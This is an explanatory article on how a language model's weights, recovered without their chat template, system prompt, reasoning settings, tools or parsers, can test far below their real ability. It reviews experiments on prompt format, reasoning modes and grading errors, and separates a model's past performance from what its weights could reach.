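# Underestimating a recovered language model when its chat template, scaffold and tools are lost

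## What is missing when only the weights and some logs survive

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the program predicted text well. People who use a chatbot or a coding agent never handle the weights directly. Other software puts their question into the form the model learned in training, adds instructions, runs any outside programs the model calls on and displays the result. The *harness* is all the surrounding material that turns a task into model input and model output into answers or actions.

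A model's weights can survive without its harness. A thief may copy only the weights, a company may close and leave only an archive of saved models, or police may seize a disk that holds the model but not the service built around it. Whoever tests such weights has to supply their own harness. If it doesn't suit the model, the model can look much weaker than it did with its original harness.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of a model that was actually lost and then recovered, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from experiments that change the prompt format, settings, tools or surrounding program of an intact model. Some comes from reported cases of the right weights running in the wrong software, and from attempts to reconstruct missing prompts and formats. The rest comes from work on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known property,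 such as a hidden ability, so that they can test methods for finding it.

### From a message to an answer

A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, even though a chat looks like an exchange of messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. In Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization", and one token covers three or four characters of English on average. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 stand for pieces of ordinary text. The other three are *special tokens*, which are reserved for structure, such as the start of a turn.

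The *chat template* is the rule for turning a conversation into one string, with markers that show who is speaking. It is usually a short program in the templating language Jinja. The example in Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* is a loop of a few lines that prints each message's role, then its content, then an end marker. A separate program, the tokenizer, then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary.

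Only now do the weights come in. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The serving software, which loads and runs the weights, picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. *Sampling settings* control this choice; a low "temperature", for example, favours the most probable tokens. The process repeats until the model produces a stop token (for Qwen's chat models, the end-of-turn marker) or reaches a length limit. A *parser* then separates the output into the reasoning, the reply for the user and any tool requests.

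A *tool* is an outside function, such as a shell, a search engine or a file editor, that the model can call but cannot run itself. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that the model writes a request as text, and the surrounding program must run the function, add the result to the conversation and start the model again. A *scaffold* is a program that repeats these steps so that the model can work through a long task. The *system prompt* is text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role, rules and available tools, and often how much it should reason.

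These markers and conventions mean nothing to a model until it is trained on them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to "What is the capital of France?" A base model, trained only to predict general text, might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because general text includes lists of such questions. A model that has undergone instruction *fine-tuning* replies that the capital is Paris. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, which developers write in the chat template. A base model therefore has no chat template, and if a recovered one performs poorly in a chat, that would not indicate a missing file.

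### One question, written out in full

Suppose a user asks for the current temperature in Paris, and the software offers one tool, a function called get_current_temperature. In the format that Qwen documents for its Qwen3 models, the model receives a single string made of these pieces, in this order:

1. a start-of-turn marker and the word "system";
2. a heading that announces tools and a sentence that permits the model to call them;
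3. the tool definition between a pair of tags, which gives the function's name, a sentence on its purpose, and the names and types of its two arguments, "location" and "unit", all in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data;
4. an instruction to write any call as a JSON object between a second pair of tags, followed by an end-of-turn marker;
5. a start-of-turn marker, the word "user", the question about Paris and an end-of-turn marker;
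6. a start-of-turn marker and the word "assistant", with nothing after them but a line break.

The input contains two complete messages and the start of a third. The *generation prompt* is the start of that third message, the final tokens of the input, which put the model at the beginning of its own turn.

Hugging Face's guide to tool use gives almost the same example, using Hermes 2 Pro, a small open model whose tool format Qwen3 largely shares. The model wrote a call with the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius". The question did not mention the country or the unit, but the system prompt included an instruction to use the local unit. The demonstration uses a dummy function that always returns 22. After that number was added to the conversation, the model wrote one sentence giving the temperature in Paris as 22°C.

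Now take out the role markers. What remains is a page of instructions about functions that runs straight into a question about Paris. Nothing shows where the developer's text stops and the user's begins, or that a reply should follow. A fine-tuned model may well answer anyway. Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, notes that models often cope with a mismatched format when the request is simple, but less reliably, and he lists the usual symptoms: echoing the user, writing both sides of the conversation, ignoring the system message, stopping in the wrong place. An older Hugging Face post, *Chat Templates*, describes the usual result of a wrong format as "severe, silent performance degradation". The word to notice is "silent". Weights accept any sequence of tokens, so the software raises no error and the investigator gets a worse answer with no hint of the cause. (The post's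 warning comes without a measurement in that passage, and the size of the effect varies a good deal.)

The markers can also fail even when they look correct on screen. If the tokenizer lacks the reserved entries for them, it splits each marker into ordinary text tokens, and the model receives a sequence quite unlike its training data. A marker can also be duplicated if the template inserts a beginning marker and the tokenizer adds another. Raschka and Hugging Face both warn about this duplication and advise formatting and tokenizing the conversation in a single call.

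If the markers are intact and only the generation prompt is missing, the string ends where the user's turn ends. A well-trained model may supply the missing header and answer, but Hugging Face warns that it may instead continue the user's message. Some models use no special tokens before a reply (Hugging Face's guide gives Llama as an example), so the setting that adds a generation prompt has no effect on them.

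Removing the tool definition is worse for an investigator, because what remains is a well-formed prompt containing an ordinary question about the weather. According to Qwen's *Function Calling*, the model would normally reply that it cannot provide real-time information. An evaluator would then record that the model cannot report current temperatures. That is true of the model as tested, but people used it with a tool that let it report them.

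A test can also fail when the input is correct, if no program reads the model's output. The model writes a correct tool call, nothing runs it, and an automatic scorer that checks for a temperature marks the JSON wrong. A parser built for another model is little better, because models format tool calls differently. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* shows a call for a similar question about London that consists of the word "call", the function's name, and the arguments in braces, with a special marker in place of quotation marks. This is not JSON. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use another format, called harmony. Some models also have *trained-in tools*, whose names and argument formats they learned during training. A substitute with the same function but a different name may not benefit from that training, and Raschka notes that using plain JSON instead of the expected tool-call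 format can lower accuracy even when the JSON is valid.

### Where each part is kept

What an investigator lacks depends largely on the kind of file recovered. Many developers publish weights in the safetensors format, with the template in a separate file. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide to bringing models to Amazon's cloud, lists three places where the template may be stored: a Jinja file, a JSON file, or a field in the tokenizer's configuration. A copy of only the large weight files would therefore lack the template.

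GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, can store the chat template in the same file as the weights. GGML's specification for the format aims for a single file with all the information needed to load the model, and NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, describes the metadata field that stores the default chat template. An investigator with a GGUF copy may therefore have a template that is missing from another copy of the same weights.

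The template may contain more than markers, and losing this one small text file can remove all of it. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt that names the model and its maker, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* points out, while Qwen3 ships without one. Qwen3's switch between answering directly and reasoning first also works through the template.

Operators who run Qwen3 on vLLM, a common serving program, specify the tool-call and reasoning parsers in the command that starts the server, separately from the weights. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* describes a similar choice at launch for NVIDIA's own serving software. Users can send sampling settings with each request. Qwen's example sends a temperature of 0.7, a cut-off that limits the choice to the likelier tokens, a repetition penalty and a maximum length of 512 tokens. No one is required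 to save these values with the weights.

The parts furthest from the weights are the developer's own system prompt, its scaffold and the working code of its tools, which it has the least reason to share. Lambert adds that OpenAI and other providers place instructions above the system message a customer writes, and may or may not reveal them. Even a complete record of what a customer sent would therefore omit part of the model's input.

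The table shows what each kind of recovery typically preserves.

| Part | Usual place | Bare weight files | Single GGUF file | Full model folder | Copy of the serving machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | Weight files | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vocabulary and special tokens | Tokenizer files | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Chat template and any default system prompt | Tokenizer files | no | usually | usually | usually |
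| Parsers and sampling settings | Serving code or single requests | no | rarely | in part | mostly |
| Developer's system prompt, scaffold and tools | Private systems | no | no | no | sometimes |

Logs can fill some of these gaps, depending on when the software recorded them. A log of the finished string, taken just before tokenization, preserves the template's markers, the system prompt and the tool definitions. If the software logged the messages before applying the template, the log contains their text but not the markers. A log of only the final answers shows what the model achieved but very little about how it did so.

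### Why the error mostly runs one way

The *raw score* is the result when an investigator tests the weights with a generic or minimal harness. The *elicited score* is the best result after serious work on prompts, scaffold, tools or further training. For the same starting weights and the same test,

$$\text{elicitation gap} = \text{elicited score} - \text{raw score}.$$

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any effort to bring out what a model can already do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about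 one testing configuration. This clearly applies to a raw score from recovered weights.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran one version of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with several scaffolds. A basic scaffold scored 30%. The most elaborate one, which had more tools and used a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step, scored 38%, a difference too small for METR to call statistically significant. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than the basic one, and METR remarked on how easily slightly different prompting or scaffolding can lower performance by accident. Even a careful team with an intact model therefore found it easier to lower the score than to raise it, though GPT-4 is an old model and the results are weak evidence about current ones.

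This is to be expected because a working program or a correct proof needs a long run of right tokens, which a broken template can easily interrupt but does not produce by chance. METR's companion guidelines for evaluators (METR, 2024) call a failure "spurious" when it does not stem from the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it everywhere. One example is agent code that formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off the task instructions. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, count as "real". Most failures caused by a lost template are spurious in this sense. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment, and they can be hard to tell apart in practice because an investigator who does not know the right format may not recognise that an easy fix exists.

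Evaluations can also overestimate a model. The model may find a published solution with a search tool, have memorised the answer from its training data, or guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to look for signs of this, such as long verbatim quotations from known solutions or occasional success on tasks that should be far too hard. These problems can inflate scores whether or not the harness has been lost, and evaluators can find many of them by reading the transcripts.

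The more important exception occurs when the new harness is better than the original. An investigator may give an old model a stronger scaffold, more attempts per task or tools that its developer never built. The higher score then shows what the weights can do with that help, even though no user ever saw the model do it. If a company had deployed GPT-4 with METR's basic scaffold, the 38% measured with the elaborate scaffold would overstate the performance its customers got.

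### Past performance and reachable performance

Whether that higher score counts as an error depends on what the investigator wants to know. A court or an accident investigator would ask about *past performance*, which is what the model did in its original deployment. Someone worried about leaked weights would ask about *reachable performance*, which is what the weights could do for anyone who has them today.

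Reconstructing how the model performed in the past requires the original harness, including its faults. If the developer's browser tool failed on half of all websites, using a repaired browser would make the reconstruction less accurate. Logs of real sessions are better evidence of past performance than any new test because they record what happened.

If the aim is to estimate what performance someone could reach with the model, the original harness is only one of many setups to consider. METR's guidelines explicitly target the abilities someone could reach with a plausible amount of extra work, not those of the model as it stands, partly because a person who steals a model can fine-tune it and build new tools for it. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power, so the same weights are more dangerous with some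 actors than with others.

At least for models still in service, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, in a passage reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A recovered model's expected use lies in the past, and the investigator may have to infer it from fragments.

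An agent's past performance can differ greatly from the performance its weights can reach. Suppose a deployed agent solved 40% of a set of tasks. Years later, an investigator runs its weights in a generic harness and gets 15%, then builds a modern scaffold and gets 60%. The 15% is too low for both past and reachable performance. The 60% is too high for past performance and only a lower bound on reachable performance, because a better scaffold might reach 70%, and failed attempts to build one would not by themselves prove it impossible.

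## Experiments that change only the prompt format or chat template

One way to estimate the effect of losing a template is to take an intact model, keep its weights and the test questions fixed, and change only the prompt's layout. An early study of this kind, by Sclar and colleagues (2023), found that superficial reformatting could greatly change accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) cite that result and note that most standard test programs still use one fixed prompt and one fixed grader.

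More recent experiments are closer to the situation of a recovered model, because some of them test models with and without the chat template or vary what goes inside it. Their results conflict on whether the template helps.

### The right template with the wrong contents

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 small open models on 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Every model received the questions in its own chat template. Li and Ni combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, and ran all 16 combinations twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two. They counted the option letter with the highest next-token value as the model's answer, so no answer could be lost in parsing the model's prose.

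Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, averaged 88.5% without examples. With the two solved examples written into the prompt just before the question, it averaged 67.7%, and under one of the four wordings it fell to 36.6%, where guessing would score 25%. Li and Ni then supplied the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, each with a question from the user and a letter from the assistant. The score under that wording rose to 89.5%. They ran this check on four models, with these results for the wording that hurt Llama-3.2-3B most:

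| Model | No examples | Two examples written before the question | Same examples as earlier chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 36.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.1% | 34.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 57.3% | 73.6% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.4% | 87.6% | 88.2% |

The template was correct in all three columns. Someone who had recovered the template file intact and followed the common practice of putting examples before a question could still have measured Llama-3.2-3B at 36.6%. A score that low would also have been hard to predict, since the same examples lowered it by only 10 to 12 points under the other three wordings.

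Ten of the 15 models were much steadier, varying by four points or less across all 32 combinations, although two of those ten were close to guessing throughout. Of 270 comparisons between pairs of models on four benchmarks, 221 had the same clear winner with and without examples. Only 16 reversed, and 15 of those involved Llama-3.2-3B. A wrong layout therefore seems to lower most models' scores slightly and a few models' scores a great deal. This is a problem for an investigator who has only one model and no record of its proper scores.

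A model's total score can also stay steady while the questions it gets right change. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B moved by only 1.1 points across prompts, yet Li and Ni put the reliability of a single prompt, as a measure of which questions are hard for the model, at 0.65 out of 1. Roughly a third of the question-to-question variation under one prompt did not carry over to the others. A single failed attempt in one format is therefore weak evidence that a recovered model could not do a particular task, even when the benchmark total barely moves.

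### When the template lowers the score

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, gave six chat models the same 200 mathematics questions with and without each model's template. All six were less accurate with the template, although removing it should hurt accuracy if the template is part of what the model learned. They ran the comparison to get a sound baseline for the unmodified models while reproducing a method that skips or repeats some of a model's layers.

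The size of the drop varied enormously. For Qwen3-8B it was half a point, which on 200 questions is one question, and for Qwen2.5-3B it was four questions. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Llama-3.2-3B lost 15.5 and 18 points, and Qwen3-32B, the largest of the six, went from 40% to 1%. (For three of the models the template run also included a system message, so the comparison is not purely about markers.)

A score of 1% from a 32-billion-parameter model looks more like a fault in the test than a weak model, and other results from the same team suggest the cause. Their prompt asked for only the final answer, inside a LaTeX box, and the software stopped the model after 50 tokens, so a model that began with a sentence or two of explanation would be cut off before it reached the box. The prompt also contained a worked example ("What is 1+1?"), and the template run put the entire prompt in one user message.

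In a separate comparison on 10,000 questions, Westerhoff and colleagues also tried the template with the worked example as an earlier chat turn, the arrangement that fixed Llama-3.2-3B's poor results in Li and Ni's tests. The table shows both comparisons.

| Model | 200 questions: no template | 200 questions: template around the whole text | 10,000 questions: no template | 10,000 questions: template, example as a chat turn |
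|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

When the example had its own turn, Qwen3-32B scored higher with its template than without it, and the template lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by less than one point instead of 18. The last column also uses a different instruction and grading program, so the separate turn may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, these results make it unlikely that the template itself disables Qwen3-32B.

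Missing boxes don't explain all of the contrary evidence. Westerhoff and colleagues also ran a version in which the software wrote the opening of the assistant's answer, and every model then boxed all of its answers. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still scored three to four points below their results without a template. The different wording might explain that, or these models may be slightly worse at giving an immediate answer in chat mode. Either way, an investigator can't assume that a correct template always gives the higher score, and running both versions takes little effort.

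Westerhoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce the scores published by the method's original developers, a task similar to rebuilding a harness on a small scale. The developers reported 57.4% for Qwen3-8B on the easiest level of a mathematics test. Westerhoff and colleagues measured 9.9% with the chat template, which the developers' released evaluation code applies, and 39.7% without it. They had good reason to think they were using the right questions, because their results for Llama-3.2-3B differed from the published ones by a total of only about six points across five difficulty levels. Following the documented format therefore left them 47 points below the published score, even though they had the intact weights and the released code.

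The template's effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. With the worked example added, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without the template and 71.6% with it, so the template's penalty shrank from about 30 points to about two. On the next two difficulty levels, the model scored slightly higher with the template.

### Why plain text can work so well

Without its template, a chat model largely goes back to continuing documents. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", without a template and collected 16,000 continuations from each. When they put an opening such as "Let's think step by step." inside a standard template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. Without the template, the models mostly wrote coherent text on topics of their own. OpenAI's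 gpt-oss models produced programming material 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while the Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

Template-free prompts may do well on short tests because a solved exam question followed by an unsolved one is an ordinary document, and the answer naturally comes next. The chat template makes the model respond as an assistant, which tends to explain things, and a harness that allows 50 tokens penalises explanation. The advantage could easily reverse with a longer limit or a task that needs planning. None of these experiments tests that directly, because they all use short questions.

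Long outputs carry another risk without a template. Kwon and Zou counted an output as degenerate when it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. That happened in 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek's models and 10.3% of those from Qwen's, and more than 96% of such loops ran on until the token limit. In a one-letter quiz this hardly matters, but a loop at step 12 of a 40-step task would end the attempt. (Their prompts were deliberately empty of content and their sampling was fairly random, so the rates for real tasks may be lower.)

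Kwon and Zou also warn against inferring a model's abilities from these spontaneous texts. The gpt-oss models wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet they don't necessarily score worse than other models on legal benchmarks. If someone loads recovered weights, types a few words and gets a stream of exam questions, they can learn something about the training data, but not much about what the model can do.

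The amount of post-training a model has had should matter too, since a base model never learned the chat template's markers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated the effects of post-training and prompt format with a crossed design. They used 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an "aligned" version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Each model could receive a prompt as plain text or inside the aligned model's chat template. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games.

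With each model in its native format, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format seems to have affected the margin, but the base models kept a large lead in every format, including the chat template, which they were not trained on. The fall from 9.7 to about 5 is only a rough guide to how much the format mattered, because a ratio of wins doesn't measure the size of each win and the researchers excluded pairs with unreliable outputs.

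Predicting what people do in a bargaining game is very different from writing code or answering science questions, and aligned models did better at one-shot games and lottery choices. The method still applies to a recovered model. Testing two models in both formats shows whether a difference in their results comes from the weights. An investigator who suspects that a file holds a base model, or a partly trained one, could run the same comparison against any related model whose identity is known.

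Leaving out the chat template can also change how often a model refuses requests, so a score measured without the template may reflect a change in willingness as well as ability.

### Wrong answers and unread answers

Some of the largest score drops in this literature arose in grading, after the model had answered correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested open models of one to eight billion parameters on five benchmarks, with 500 questions for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt. They used five versions of every prompt: a paraphrase, a reordering of the instructions, three solved examples, a less direct framing, and a format change, which on the reasoning benchmarks asked the model to reason before answering. The grader read only the first character of the output, so it could miss a correct answer that came after the reasoning.

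On ARC-Challenge, which is harder than ARC-Easy, five models averaged 79.6% over the four ordinary versions of the prompt. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the average fell to 14.2%. The outputs began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and the grader marked them wrong even if the correct answer followed.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then extracted the answers again from the models' existing outputs. Searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought the average back to 75.5%. A second method, which added "Final answer:" to the end of each output and had the model produce one letter, gave 80.8%. The two methods mostly agreed, except on Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the first and 89.6% with the second. Some of its outputs repeated themselves up to the 256-token limit, which caused errors in the text search.

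All five broken scores were below 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that has lost an ability should fall towards the guessing rate, so a score well below it strongly suggests that the grader is failing to recognise the answers. The same reasoning applies to another result in the audit. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 91.6 points between its best and worst prompts. Its worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, while guessing would score about 50%. The model was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, so the grader most likely missed its answers, though Karmakar and Chatterjee report the gap simply as sensitivity to the prompt.

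Grading problems can also create a false difference between two models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. All 12 fine-tuned versions scored worse on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points, and the team took this for forgetting. When they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals. That lead is about five answers out of 300, so it is not good evidence that fine-tuning helped, but it undercuts the claim that the models had forgotten anything.

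The letter-only format did not help on every task. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. These questions apparently require some written working, so a format that forbids it understates the model's ability. An investigator therefore has to choose the answer format for each kind of task.

The prompt asked for the answer on a line of its own, but an earlier version of the Greek team's grader scanned the whole response and took the last option it found as the answer. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong, it was graded on the last option its explanation mentioned. On one set of questions, this error alone produced an apparent gap of 29.8 points in favour of the fine-tuned model, which wrote less.

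Missing answer lines account for much of what remained. The team's Qwen-based model scored 83.3% on mathematics in Greek against 92.9% for the original. It left out the requested line in 18.2% of its responses, and among responses that contained the line the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. (Dropping the other responses may also drop harder questions, so the true difference could be larger than that.)

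Re-grading only works if the output contains the answer. In one test, Westerhoff and colleagues instructed models to write the result as a box containing the word "ANSWER", meant as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B copied the word literally in 43.8% of its outputs. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.1%, because 99.5% of its outputs ended without a box. With the 1+1 example added to the prompt, their scores rose to 33.7% and 22.6%, respectively. A better grader could not have found most of those answers in the original outputs, because the models had not yet written them.

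A low token limit similarly reduced Qwen3-32B's scores, even without a template and with its reasoning mode off. On the second-hardest of five levels, the model scored 16.6% with 50 tokens and 70.6% with 1,024. On the hardest, its score rose from 5.6% to 37.0%, though more than a third of its answers were still unfinished at the higher limit. Correcting these low scores required rerunning the model with a higher limit.

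Llama-3.2-3B's drop on ARC-Easy had a different cause. The grader read the model's preferred letter correctly and no token limit cut it off, but the letter was wrong. The model's ability to answer showed only under another layout. This is the hardest kind of error to detect after a recovery, because the logs look like those of a model that doesn't know the material. It is practical to start with the check that takes the least effort, which is re-grading the saved outputs, then raise the token limit, and then vary the layout. All of this requires saving full outputs, which Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend so that others can score them again.

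Scoring by likelihood avoids parsing but needs a check of its own. In the bargaining games, Shapira and colleagues compared the probabilities of the allowed decision words:

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{\sum_{d} p(d)}$$

The sum runs over every allowed decision $d$. The formula always returns an answer, even when the model puts almost all its probability on other text. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.006 and "reject" 0.002. The formula reports 75% for accepting, although more than 99% of the probability is on other text. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model gave the allowed words less than 80% of its probability on average. Base models fell far below that threshold on some prompts written in natural language or stripped of structure. With recovered weights, the total probability on the allowed answers is worth recording alongside the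 score, because a low total is one of the few visible signs that the format doesn't suit the model.

### Whether newer and larger models are less sensitive

Within some families, larger models were less sensitive to the prompt. In Li and Ni's tests, the gap between the best and worst prompt for Qwen2.5 models fell from 26 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 4 at 1.5 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. For Meta's models, however, the gap rose from 45 points for Llama-3.2-1B to 52 for Llama-3.2-3B. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and sensitivity among ten models. On SST-2, for example, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini varied by 8.4 points and the 7.2-billion-parameter Mistral-7B by 50. Their figures probably overstate the models' own sensitivity, since a grader that reads one character adds errors, so Li and Ni's likelihood scores are the better guide for this question.

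Newer releases did not clearly vary less than older ones. Li and Ni compared Qwen2 with its successor, Qwen2.5, at three sizes. Qwen2.5 varied more than Qwen2 at 0.5 billion parameters (26 points against 8) and 1.5 billion (4 against 2), but slightly less at 7 billion (1.1 against 1.4). Qwen3-32B, from a later generation, had the largest drop in the template comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues.

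The accuracy figures in all these experiments come from models with at most 36 billion parameters, nearly always on questions with short answers. They don't directly measure the effect on a frontier model working as an agent. In that setting, the template also has to format tool calls and results over many turns, and one badly formatted turn can cause errors in later ones.

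## Experiments that change the system prompt, reasoning setting or sampling

Even with the right markers in the right places, a recovered model can run in a weaker mode than its users knew. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a few words in the system prompt or template control whether and at what length they do this. If those words are missing, the template still looks complete and the model still answers fluently.

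### How a phrase becomes a switch

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to reason at three levels of effort. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt sets the level, and higher levels lead to longer reasoning on average. The default is medium, according to OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, so a tester who doesn't know about this line may test the model at medium without realizing that a higher level exists.

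NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how such a switch is trained into the weights. The team paired prompts with two responses each, one with long reasoning and one without. The system instruction was "detailed thinking on" for the first and "detailed thinking off" for the second. After training on many such pairs, the model reasons at length or not depending on which instruction it receives. The phrase's ordinary meaning probably matters little, so an investigator who uses different words to ask for long reasoning may not get the same effect.

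An Yang and colleagues' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3 was trained to turn reasoning on or off in response to flags in the user's message or system prompt. The chat template can also turn reasoning off. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), it does this by writing an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, so the model goes straight to its answer. Qwen3 reasons by default, so losing this switch would not weaken it, but copying a harness that had reasoning turned off would. The flags became more reliable with further training. On an in-house test that changed the flag during a conversation, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the training stage that introduced the flags and 98.9 after the last stage. In a recovered intermediate version, the correct flag may therefore sometimes fail.

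Newer models still use such switches. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a number from 1 to 100 in a line at the start of its system prompt, and *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces a line with the number set to 75. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy and output length both rise steadily with this number. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model with regular, medium-effort and off modes. Medium effort uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the regular mode and lowers accuracy by about 9%.

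### The same weights in each mode

The developers' own scores show how much these switches can affect performance. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. For each model, the last column gives a test on which its score changed little.

| Model | Setting | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | A test that changed little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
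| gpt-oss-120b | low | 50.4% | 67.1% | general knowledge (MMLU): 85.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 80.0% | 73.1% | 88.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 92.5% | 80.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | off | 16.7% | 56.6% | following instructions (IFEval): 89.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | on | 72.5% | 76.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | off | 24.7% | 62.9% | open-ended chat (Arena-Hard): 96.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | on | 81.5% | 71.1% | 95.6 |

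An investigator who checks a rebuilt harness with a general-knowledge quiz or a few friendly conversations could easily miss a fault that lowers the model's mathematics score by more than 50 points. A few hard problems would be a much better check.

The wrong setting can also distort a comparison between models. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, almost the same as the larger gpt-oss-120b. If the larger model had been run at low effort by mistake, it would have appeared 41 points worse than a model less than a fifth of its size. Low effort also reduces scores on agent tasks. When effort was raised from low to high, gpt-oss-120b's score increased from 47.9% to 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and from 49.4% to 67.8% on simulated customer service for a shop.

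A model with reasoning off may even do worse than the one it came from. Llama-Nemotron Nano, which NVIDIA built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 95.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems with reasoning on and 36.6% with it off. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.4%.

These gaps partly reflect other settings that changed along with the reasoning switch. NVIDIA sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning on and always took the most probable token with it off. Qwen's team also changed the sampling settings between modes, and for one programming test they changed the prompt. A cleaner comparison comes from *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must coordinate to deal with a bomb that changes as they work. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with reasoning off and 59.7% with unlimited reasoning, on the same tasks with the same hints, random seeds and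 order of turns. A gap of about 39 points under matched conditions makes it unlikely that sampling explains most of the developers' results.

More reasoning generally improves scores, but not always. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent suite of medical tests, found that both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium. On simulated airline customer service, however, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high. On RULER, which tests retrieval from very long inputs, Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 95.0% with reasoning off and 92.2% with it on.

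Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning the phrase triggers. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, audio and video, included a condition in which models got the thinking prompt with an empty thought, so they wrote no reasoning. For Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 models, this prompt differed from the thinking-off prompt by an effort line or a thinking flag. Accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking off. A harness that turns reasoning on but leaves no room for it can therefore give lower accuracy than one that leaves reasoning off.

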